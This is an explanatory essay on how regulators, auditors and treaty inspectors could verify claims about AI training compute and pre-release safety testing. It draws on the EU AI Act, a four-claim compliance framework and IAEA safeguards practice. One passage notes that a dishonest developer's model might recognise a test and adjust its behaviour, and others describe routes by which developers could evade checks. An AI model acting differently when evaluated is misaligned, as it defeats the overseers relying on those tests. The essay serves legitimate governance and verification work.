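# What external verifiers of AI training compute and safety commitments should seek to establish, and from which sources

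## What is external verification of AI training, and who does it?

External verification of AI training means checking, from outside, whether a company or state tells the truth about the AI models it trains and the precautions it takes with them. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, a treaty inspector, a rival government or an independent researcher. The inspected party is the developer, data center operator or state whose claims the verifier checks. The methods are immature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers on the problem between 2023 and 2025, whereas nuclear arms inspectors have had decades to refine their methods.

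For example, a developer might say that the training run for its new model stayed below the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on the model's maker. The Act as adopted sets this threshold at 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a page with the Act's text as of July 2026, a developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or of learning that it will, and must supply the information that proves that the threshold has been or will be reached.

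A developer whose model stays below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, and normally does not. When the Commission receives no notice, it cannot tell whether the developer stayed below the threshold, miscounted, or knowingly crossed it without reporting. To find out, the Commission has to ask the developer and have some way of checking the answer.

### What the developer would be declaring

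Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic that AI models run on, which they do much faster than ordinary hardware. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to make it. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so ten thousand chips running for a thousand hours make ten million chip-hours. Multiplying chip-hours by the number of operations each chip actually performs in an hour gives the total FLOP.

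The same chips can be used for training, which produces a model or develops an existing one further, or for inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs such as answers to customers' questions. The EU threshold concerns training, so a verifier who knows only that a building holds twenty thousand chips in use doesn't know whether anybody has crossed it.

A declaration is a statement by the inspected party of what chips it has, what it did with them or what safeguards it applies. For training compute, it might be a single number of FLOP. A declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. For example, a developer might give the right number for one run but leave out a later stage of training in another data center, which would make the declaration correct but incomplete. Completeness is usually harder to check, because a verifier can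 compare a declared number with the logs and power meters of a particular data center but has no obvious place to look for an undeclared run.

EU law draws nearly the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance, and requires it to warn the developer of fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. A plain question is therefore useful because it can get a declaration from a developer that had said nothing, and the developer risks a fine if that declaration is wrong.

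### Why verifiers start with the chips

Training takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a verifier could in principle try to track any of these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to track compute. Developers of the most capable models cannot do without it, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms because they take up physical space and resources. Chips can also be counted. A supplier can withhold them, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it has spread. Finally, few firms are involved in producing them, and TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

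Computing power is also concentrated by country. The Next Web (2026), citing preliminary findings from a UN scientific panel on AI, reports that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. On these figures, a verification deal between the two governments would cover most of this computing power.

Not all five grounds help with our case. A supplier's ability to withhold chips matters to someone who wants to stop a training run, but does little for someone who wants to know how large a finished run was. It's more useful to them that the size of a run can be calculated from the number of chips and the hours they ran. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that specialized chips outperform other hardware by so much that they should stay central however AI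 methods change. Verifiers could instead try to account for electricity or algorithms, but Baker and colleagues point out that these have broader uses than AI chips do. For example, a power bill alone doesn't show whether the electricity went to a training run or an aluminum smelter.

The approach works less well at small scale. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because a lower threshold would intrude on smaller clusters and eventually on consumer hardware. Another reason is that verification often relies on random samples and approximations, which can miss small violations. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

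The two reports start from different assumptions about how long frontier AI development will require large amounts of compute. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can achieve. Baker and colleagues observe that frontier development still took thousands of chips in 2025, even after the advances behind DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model known for its efficient training. These positions are compatible because Harack and colleagues are testing a worst case, while Baker and colleagues are describing current practice. But if the worst case comes true, a fixed threshold will cover less AI development each year, and a verifier could confirm full compliance with a rule that no longer offers much protection.

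### What compute leaves unseen

Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce very different models. Total compute doesn't show which algorithms the developer used, what was in the training data, or how the model responds when a user asks for help with a weapon. Physical instruments on the chips could not show what was being computed either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses power meters and bandwidth monitors that could report chip-level energy use and communication patterns and detect tampering.

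The Board notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, because interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, cannot yet reliably establish what happens inside them. It thinks verifiers could check other things now or in the near future: how much compute a developer has, where that compute is located, how the developer divides it between training and inference, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety testing protocols.

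The Board lists several ways to check such things, including human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and protection for employees who speak up. Only some of these start from the chips. I would therefore treat compute as the starting point for verification rather than all of it. By examining compute, a verifier can learn where large-scale work happened and how much of it there was, and so which models, data and records to ask about next.

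### Checking, testing, rule-making and enforcement

Suppose a rule requires developers to test every frontier model for weapons-related risks before wide release. Evaluating a model means running those tests to learn how dangerous it is. To verify compliance, a verifier has to establish that the tests took place, that they were run on the model the developer later released, and that they produced the results the developer reported. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier with excellent tests can still fail, because the developer's secrets may rule out running the tests confidentially or because there may be a hidden model that nobody thought to test.

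Setting the rule is another separate job. Proving that a run used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't establish whether danger begins at that number. Baker and colleagues leave that large question to other work.

Enforcement comes after verification, and in nuclear non-proliferation different bodies do the two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The field also offers a useful precedent for handling obstruction, because an inspected party's refusal to cooperate may give the verifier grounds to presume a violation without finding one.

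The EU has given most of these jobs to the Commission, which can amend the criteria for designating models as systemic risks, request information, evaluate models and impose fines. The Commission therefore does not have to hand its findings to another body for enforcement, as the IAEA does. But because the Commission can fine developers, they have a reason to tell it no more than it asks for.

### What the European Commission may demand

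Of the verifiers discussed here, the European Commission has the clearest legal right to inspect a developer's internal workings. Its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its AI Office, the unit in charge, prefers to begin with technical dialogues and may use formal powers if these are not enough. These powers include fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and requests that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

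If the developer in our case answers a request for information but the answer doesn't settle the matter, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act permits the AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the European Commission, to evaluate the model. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, provides for access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluators. This precaution is sensible because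 a developer who can watch a test can learn to prepare for it. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous twelve months.

On paper, the Commission is much better equipped to check what a developer has declared than to discover what it has left out, because all this access is to a model the Commission already knows about. The regulation's list includes the infrastructure that hosts the model, but not the rest of the developer's chips, where an undeclared run might have taken place. The Commission could ask about those chips under its power to request information, but it would then have to judge another declaration from the developer. It can designate a model that nobody notified, but only after becoming aware of it. Some channels for that now exist, including a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and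 a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Mätzler dates the European Commission's first formal requests under the EU AI Act to 24 August 2026; Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Neither account mentions a check on a compute total. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by Heise.de, adds that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it need not rely only on what developers tell it.

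### Verifiers with weaker rights, or none

California, New York and Illinois have been central to the US debate over state rules for frontier developers. An auditor should check whether any such statute grants a right to see internal records or only obliges the developer to publish something. Without a statutory right, an auditor sees only what the contract with the developer allows. Government AI security institutes face a similar limit. The UK's institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to compel them to hand over a model. Such testing can still be thorough, but a developer can decline it, and an institute that wants to be invited back has some reason to be accommodating.

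Independent researchers without access rely on public sources, such as the product itself, company statements and satellite images of data centers. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing the public product is not enough: it misses systems that the developer uses internally, a dishonest developer might recognize the test and adjust its behavior, and a model's answers reveal little about its training history. The third limit matters most for measuring training compute, because researchers can't read the number of FLOP used in training from the product.

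Rival states can add intelligence operations to the satellite images without anyone's permission. Harack and colleagues call this unilateral verification, and think it can show broadly what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power. It does not reliably show what the chips compute, so Harack and colleagues look to cooperative verification for that, in which the inspected party actively helps prove its compliance.

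Cloud companies could also act as checkers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible. It also notes that controls based on chip location have a weakness, because a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

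### Treaty inspectors

No international inspectorate for AI exists. IAEA inspectors have a treaty right to enter nuclear sites, but nobody has a similar right to enter a data center and find out what its chips have been used for. The United States and China made AI talks a deliverable of their May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the concerns that leave any such talks vulnerable.

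Verification is difficult partly because proving compliance can reveal secrets. A state that shows inspectors enough to establish what it trained may also reveal how it trained the model or what its military uses it for. One proposed solution is a neutral data center that both sides build and guard together, where agreed checks could run on secret material without either side seeing it.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a wide range of expert estimates for verification hardware that would work between states, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

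## Which claims does a verifier have to establish?

Suppose a treaty or statute prohibits a developer from conducting a training run above a set FLOP total unless it has declared the run and tested the model first. No single record could show that a developer has complied. The verifier has to break the rule into smaller factual claims that records or measurements could contradict and that, if all true, mean the developer has complied.

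*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" before discussing three complementary approaches to verifying such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. That order seems right, because the United States and China cannot usefully debate whether to rely on inspectors or on devices attached to chips until they agree on what either is supposed to establish.

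### Four claims that together imply compliance

Baker and colleagues began with the IAEA's practice of checking that a state's declarations are correct and complete. They added a further requirement, because a developer can describe its training truthfully and still have broken the rule. For instance, it might openly declare a model and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. They also divided completeness in two, which gives four claims:

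- 1A: the developer used its compute as it declared.
- 1B: those declared uses have the properties that the rule requires.
- 2A: the clusters that the verifier knows about had no large undeclared uses.
- 2B: no large undeclared clusters exist.

A cluster here means AI chips under one entity's control, even if they stand in many different places.

A verifier who establishes all four claims has established compliance, because any way of breaking the rule makes at least one claim false. Suppose a developer broke the rule by carrying out a large run without a test. If it declared the run accurately, its own account will show that the test is missing, so 1B is false. If it declared the run inaccurately, 1A is false. An undeclared run makes 2A false if it used known chips and 2B false if it used unknown chips.

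In practice, the verifier will not be fully certain of any claim. If it is 95% sure of each, it can only count on being 80% sure that all four are true, because the four 5% risks may add up to 20%. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence in compliance. To guarantee that, it would need to be 97.5% sure of each claim.

Baker and colleagues point out that the argument also has a gap. They limit all four claims to large-scale compute use, but a developer could combine several smaller violations into a large one. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer does 6 × 10^24 of a run on known chips without declaring it and another 5 × 10^24 on a cluster the verifier doesn't know about. If the verifier looks only for undeclared uses above 10^25 FLOP in each place, it will find no violation, even though the run used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

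Their remedy is a buffer, where the verifier could halve the threshold each time it splits a claim in two. After two splits, it would look for violations above 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the limit, under each of the four resulting claims. Four amounts below a quarter of the limit can't add up to more than the limit. But the checks now have to detect amounts a quarter of the size, which a previously tolerable measurement error may be large enough to hide.

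### Narrower rules need fewer claims

A verifier doesn't have to establish all four claims for every rule. If a treaty only caps how much computing power each party may own, the verifier can ask for a list of clusters and then establish 2B, because the cap applies whatever the chips are doing. If a rule only requires companies to run the model their customers are paying for, 1A is enough.

Because our rule is a prohibition, the verifier has to account for all the compute that could have gone into a prohibited run. But Baker and colleagues note that for a rule about development, the verifier doesn't have to confirm every detail of how a company serves its customers. It can establish how much compute went to development and how much to other purposes, then examine only the development. Cloud companies might supply that breakdown by classifying the jobs on their machines. Another option is to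 lock some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. Neither method requires reading customers' prompts.

Engineers are already working on ways to verify individual claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples: certain chips are doing only inference, the model running on them is a specific one that has passed certain tests, and training follows agreed code and data. All three concern chips that the verifier can already reach, and verifying them would not reveal a hidden cluster. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims have priority, because some verification tools can be used for several rules while others work for only one claim.

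The same limit applies to more technical work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses only 1A and 2A. Even if its method worked perfectly, the verifier would need other evidence on whether a declared model had passed its tests and whether other clusters existed.

### A split that follows the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem by where the chips are. Their starting principle is that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a "control regime", which in their version means keeping the chips in monitored facilities. For an agreement to hold, nobody may misuse the chips under control, all new chips must come under control, and the verifier must find any existing chips outside it.

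The two schemes overlap. Baker and colleagues' claims 1A, 1B and 2A all concern misuse of chips the verifier already knows about. Claim 2B covers both new chips that don't reach a monitored facility and old chips that nobody declared.

The four claims are more useful for investigating a particular developer because they distinguish between lying about a declared run, openly doing something forbidden, and running an undeclared job. Each violation calls for different evidence. A verifier who suspects a lie about a declared run might rerun part of the training, but that wouldn't help with a job the developer never declared.

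Under the scheme that follows the chips, most existing chips would come under control through declarations when a country joins the agreement. If every chip made afterwards goes to a monitored facility, the verifier only has to complete the search for hidden chips once, because the hidden stock can't grow. If some new chips keep going elsewhere, it has to repeat the search. Records from chip factories therefore help count the chips and also determine how long a successful search stays valid. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on the misuse of controlled chips than on new and hidden ones.

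Their scheme also combines verification with control. When inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they may switch the chips off. This would prevent further misuse without establishing what the chips had done before. A regulator that can only ask questions and read records doesn't have this fallback, so it has to establish 1A, 1B and 2A from the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

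Neither scheme has a separate heading for who is using the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) does, because export controls depend on the user. It distinguishes where a chip is, who buys or accesses it, and what it is used for. Our rule also depends on the user, though less obviously. If a developer rents from three cloud companies under three names, each company might truthfully report a job below the threshold. The verifier could add up the jobs only after finding out that the same developer ran them all.

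### The rule as a table of claims

Turning the rule into claims requires deciding when the test must take place. A developer can't test a model before training it, so "tested first" can't mean before the run begins. One workable reading is that the developer declares the run before starting, pauses when total training compute reaches the threshold, tests a saved copy of the model, and continues only when the test is complete. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest testing at regular intervals of training compute. Under this reading, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the claims are as follows.

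| Claim | What would show it to be false | Records that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: Each declared job took place as declared, including its FLOP total and the model it started from | Chip-hours or power use far above what the declared total requires; a rerun of part of the training gives a different result; a job declared as inference turns out to be training | Job logs, saved copies of the model, training code, lists of training data, power readings, cloud bills |
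| 1B: The developer declared every run above 10^25 before it started, and tested the model before the total passed 10^25 | A declaration dated after the start; a saved copy from beyond the threshold that is older than the test report; a test on a different model | Dated declarations, digital fingerprints of the tested copy, the evaluators' own notes, test reports |
| 2A: The known clusters carried out no undeclared training that could bring a run above 10^25 | Many chip-hours that belong to no declared job; heavy power use while the chips were supposedly idle | Chip inventories, job logs, power and network measurements, the cloud company's customer accounts |
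| 2B: The developer controls no undeclared cluster that could carry out such a run or a substantial part of one | More chips sold to the developer than it has declared; a data center missing from its list; a credible account from an employee | Manufacturers' sales records, customs and shipping records, building permits, satellite images, electricity records |

A single record may bear on more than one claim. Suppose the developer declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and each of its chips performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The run should then have taken 6.25 million chip-hours, but the cloud company's bills show 8 million, enough for about 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The run may have been larger than declared, which would make 1A false, or the extra 1.75 million chip-hours may have gone to an undeclared job, which would make 2A false. Both claims could also be true if the chips ran less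 efficiently than the verifier assumed. The bills alone can't show which explanation is right, so the verifier would next check the job logs.

The table also doesn't specify how small a cluster the verifier may ignore under 2B. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over nine months, while 100 chips would need almost eight years. A limit on total FLOP therefore implies a limit on cluster size only if a time period is also specified. Some proposals address this by limiting speed as well. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit at 10^20. The size below which a site escapes detection is a separate problem.

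### How the wording decides what can be checked

A rule may sound strict without specifying what a verifier should check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a provision as a rule on evaluation or verification only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something and specifies what. A duty to carry out an annual audit doesn't qualify if the law doesn't state what the audit must examine. A developer could prove compliance with such a duty by producing a dated report on almost any subject.

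Undefined terms cause similar trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after the US passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of which "critical" incidents companies had to report. The paper also discusses a framework that would require developers to have models evaluated before release by CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards and testing. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. Under a rule like this, a verifier might correctly find that the developer had complied even though nobody had completed a test. A requirement that a model be "tested first" has to specify who does the testing and whether the model must pass.

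Words such as "all" and "any" can also make a claim harder to verify. Baker and colleagues think their methods could check a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about 100% of it. A developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of data and very little compute, and the methods don't work at that small a scale.

The event that triggers a duty matters just as much. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. This trigger is easy to check because outsiders can see whether a public service exists, but it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Zhao contrasts this with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,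 for checkpoints that apply once a model demonstrates specified dangerous capabilities. To check that trigger, a verifier would depend on tests during development and on someone inside the company to run them. A FLOP threshold is between the two in difficulty, since outsiders can't see when a model crosses it, but checking it doesn't require judging what the model can do.

### What counts as one training run

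"Run" may be the hardest word in our rule to define, because developers rarely make a model in one uninterrupted job. They usually train it on a very large body of text, then on selected material, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

Suppose these stages take 8 × 10^24, 1.5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If each stage counts as a separate run, the developer stays below the threshold of 10^25. If all three count as one run, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, and the developer has to stop for a test partway through the reinforcement learning. Counting each stage separately would make the rule nearly worthless, because a developer could stay below any threshold by dividing its work into enough stages. Counting them together is more sensible, but the verifier then needs to know, for every job, which saved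 copy of the model the job started from and how much compute had already gone into that copy.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model has to generate many attempts for scoring, and generating them is ordinary inference. A developer might generate the attempts in one data center and update the model in another. If only the updates count, the declared total could be far below the compute used to improve the model. The developer could truthfully claim that the first data center did "only inference", but the verifier would learn very little from that claim.

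In other cases, another developer carried out the earlier stages. Many models are free to download, and a company that improves one does only the last part of the training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training under a coalition led by the United States and China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it would prohibit training above a total of 10^24 FLOP and set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning further work on an existing model. The separate limit lets a verifier check the later work without reconstructing the original developer's total. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities. This is closer to what policymakers care about, but the verifier couldn't rely on chip-hours alone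 and would have to test the model before and after each modification.

Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is even more awkward. A developer might use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on answers from a large one that took 2 × 10^25 to train. The small model falls well below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model far above it. Adding the large model's full total would put a company over the threshold even if it had used only a few thousand of the model's answers. It might also be impossible, since the small model's developer may not know how much compute the large one took. Counting only the compute that produced the answers is more practical, but if the large model belongs to another company, that company has the best records.

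Those records may also be disputed. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless. A treaty that counted distillation towards a model's total would require the two governments to agree on facts like these.

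A reasonable definition for our rule would count the compute used in every stage that contributed to the model's weights and in the inference that produced its training material. The developer would also have to name any other model whose outputs it used, without adding that model's training compute to its own. This definition wouldn't capture everything a small model gains from a large one, but a verifier could check most of what it requires against existing records.

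### What a verified FLOP count leaves open

A run that verifiably stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP complies with our rule, so the developer doesn't have to test the resulting model. But a verifier can't tell from the FLOP total whether that model is dangerous. Where nobody can target the harmful models precisely, Baker and colleagues suggest a cautious threshold that policymakers reassess from time to time. The drawback is that more harmless models have to go through the same procedure.

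Existing proposals give little confidence that anyone knows where to set a compute limit. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training above a specified total. Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit, at 10^24, Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10^25, and Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* both set theirs at 10^27, a thousand times the lowest. The proposals differ in other ways too, so some spread is to be expected, but good evidence on the level at which training becomes dangerous would presumably have brought the limits closer together.

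The link between compute and danger is just as uncertain for military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes monitoring the compute that countries use to develop military AI, and argues that this could support arms control agreements if research confirms a robust relationship between limits on compute and lower risk. The same condition applies to treaties on civilian models.

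Another option is to base the rule on the danger itself. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favor thresholds for when the automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and want companies to move resources away from the riskiest work once a threshold is passed. Such a rule addresses the danger more directly, but two honest experts could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had passed the threshold. They would be much less likely to disagree about a FLOP total once they had agreed how to count.

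Our rule is a compromise because it uses the FLOP total only to decide which models need a test. Any protection it offers therefore depends mainly on 1B and the quality of the test. The rule doesn't specify the test, so a developer could comply by choosing one that even a dangerous model would pass.

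## Which open questions should be checked first?

A verifier with a small staff can't investigate all four claims equally well, so it has to decide whether to begin with the accuracy of the declared runs (1A), the required declaration and test (1B), undeclared jobs on known chips (2A) or hidden clusters (2B). Starting with whatever is easiest to check may leave a violator an easy way to avoid detection.

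### The weakest link

A verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a developer that has decided to break a rule can usually choose how. If it knows how good the verifier's checks are, it will pick the method the verifier is least likely to catch.

Suppose the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a false declaration, an 80% chance of catching a missing test, a 70% chance of catching an undeclared job on known chips and a 30% chance of catching a hidden cluster. The table compares two ways to spend more money.

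| Chance of catching a violation of | Now | After improving 1A, 1B and 2A | After improving only 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: declared uses are accurate | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 1B: declared uses follow the rule | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| 2A: no undeclared jobs on known chips | 70% | 99% | 70% |
| 2B: no hidden clusters | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Risk to a violator who picks the safest route | 30% | 30% | 60% |

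The average chance of detection starts at 67.5%. Making 1A, 1B and 2A nearly perfect raises it to about 82%, but a well-informed violator would use a hidden cluster and still have a 70% chance of escaping detection. Improving only 2B doubles that violator's chance of being caught. The gain stops once 2B reaches 70%, because an undeclared job on known chips is then just as safe for the violator.

In practice, improving the checks on 1A, 1B and 2A helps a little, because some violators can't get hidden chips. If one violator in ten has to use known chips, the overall chance of detection starts at 34%. Raising 1A, 1B and 2A to 99% increases it to 37%, while raising 2B to 60% increases it to 61%.

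The weakest check also determines how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a developer gains $100 million from a violation if it goes undetected, and nothing if the verifier finds out. With a 30% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $233 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a 60% chance, $67 million is enough. A regulator that can't improve its weakest check might raise the fine instead, though this helps little against a state that nobody can fine.

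All this assumes that the violator knows the odds of being caught and that every route takes about the same money and effort. A hidden cluster needs chips, a building, power and staff who keep quiet. A developer that rents all its computing power might prefer to risk an undeclared job on a cloud company's machines. The odds are also guesses, since nobody has caught enough violators to measure them. But the ranking matters more than the exact figures, and 2B is still the weakest claim in this example if the true chance of finding a hidden cluster is anywhere between 10% and 60%.

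### When a check is worth its cost

A verifier may have several ways to check a claim, but a check is worth doing only if at least one possible result would change what the verifier does. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of such a change the value of information.

A regulator might have to approve or suspend a developer's next training run when it believes there is a 10% chance that the developer has already broken the rule. Suppose approving a violator does $100 million of harm, suspending a compliant developer wastes $20 million, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Approval then has an expected cost of $10 million and suspension $18 million, so the regulator should approve the run unless new evidence raises the chance of a violation above about 17%, where the two expected costs are equal.

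Reviewing job logs costs $100,000 and flags 80% of violators, but also half of honest developers. Measuring power use costs $3 million and flags 60% of violators and 5% of honest developers. The log review seems the better buy because it costs a thirtieth as much and flags more violators.

Out of 1,000 developers like this one, 100 would be violators and 900 honest. The log review would flag 80 violators and 450 honest developers, so only 15% of the flagged developers would be violators. That is below the 17% threshold, so the regulator should approve the run whatever the review finds, and doing the review alone isn't worthwhile even if it's free.

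The power measurement would flag 60 violators and 45 honest developers. A flag would mean a 57% chance of a violation, and the regulator would suspend the run. The expected cost of the regulator's mistakes would fall from $10 million to $4.9 million, so the measurement would be worth up to $5.1 million, more than its $3 million cost.

The regulator can still use the log review to decide whom to measure, by reviewing everyone's logs and measuring power use only at the developers it flags. If the two inspections make unrelated errors, this costs about $7.3 million per developer, including the cost of the remaining mistakes, compared with $7.9 million for measuring everyone's power use.

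AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, proposes a similar order for an AI treaty. A monitoring network would first collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would then visit if the data contained an anomaly or a state requested a visit. They would also routinely visit the most important facilities.

The answers depend on the stakes. If approving a violator caused $200 million of harm, the regulator would suspend the run by default. A clean log review would then justify approval, and the same review would be worth $5 million.

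The calculation treats the 10% chance of a violation as fixed, but a developer that learns about the power measurements may move its violation to chips the regulator doesn't know about. An inspection can also prevent violations without changing any decision, because developers behave better when they expect one. The value of information is therefore most useful for choosing between checks of the same claim, while the weakest link is a better guide to which claim needs attention.

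### How the IAEA plans its inspections

The IAEA has long had to ration inspections. According to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*, analysts start by working out the plausible paths by which a state could break its obligations and acquire material for a nuclear weapon. They then set technical objectives for the steps along each path and choose measures that meet those objectives.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. On one path, the state diverts uranium from the plant, makes it into targets at a secret site, irradiates the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and secretly separates the plutonium. The IAEA would aim to detect each of these four steps.

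A developer might break a rule on training compute by buying chips under another name, installing them in an undeclared building, training a model there, and then presenting it as the product of a smaller run. The verifier could look for the purchase, the building, its power use, and a model that seems too capable for its declared compute.

Path analysis corrects the weakest-link argument in one respect, because a violator can choose the path with the lowest risk but has to complete every step on it. Three independent checks on that path that each catch 30% of violators would together catch about 66%. A verifier that can't reliably find hidden data centers may therefore still cover 2B reasonably well with several mediocre checks.

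The agency gives some objectives priority over others based on the state's technical capabilities, how easily the material could be used in a weapon, how well inspectors can meet the objective, and how many paths the objective covers. Where possible, planners identify more than one measure for each objective to compare their cost-effectiveness.

Under inspection rules from the late 1980s, the agency aims to detect a sudden diversion within one month if the material is unirradiated and directly usable in weapons, and within a year if it needs more processing. An AI verifier could similarly schedule its checks by cluster size. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, while 1,000 chips would need over nine months. Quarterly checks could catch an undeclared run on the smaller cluster before it crossed that threshold, but would often be too late for the larger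 one.

The older rules also specify detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. They list what inspectors must do at each type of facility but omit the objectives. The IAEA acknowledges that, as a result, it focused more on completing the listed activities than on achieving their purpose. AI auditors could easily make the same mistake with a checklist of documents.

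Under the newer approach, the agency carries out its chosen measures through an annual plan for each state. It follows up anomalies, evaluates whether the work met the objectives, and draws a new conclusion about the state every year. An AI verifier would probably have to revise its list of paths more often than the IAEA does, because developers keep changing how they train models. For example, if the list covered only training from scratch, the verifier would miss a model improved through distillation.

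### Three streams of information

The IAEA uses three kinds of information: what a state reports, what the agency collects through its own inspections and instruments, and other material such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other states. Most of it comes from the first two.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes much of the IAEA system's success to comparing states' declarations with inspectors' measurements and outsiders' observations. To get a false declaration past the agency, a state has to make it consistent with both. Krawec recommends the same approach for AI, combining voluntary disclosures, open sources, and outside checks such as inspections and compute monitoring.

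Krawec goes through 24 IAEA tools, looks for AI equivalents, and considers how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could be ready. The three tools discussed in detail come out very differently:

- A database of public information rates high. The IAEA's version gathers news, papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to confirm or discard. An AI version could add patent filings and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent.
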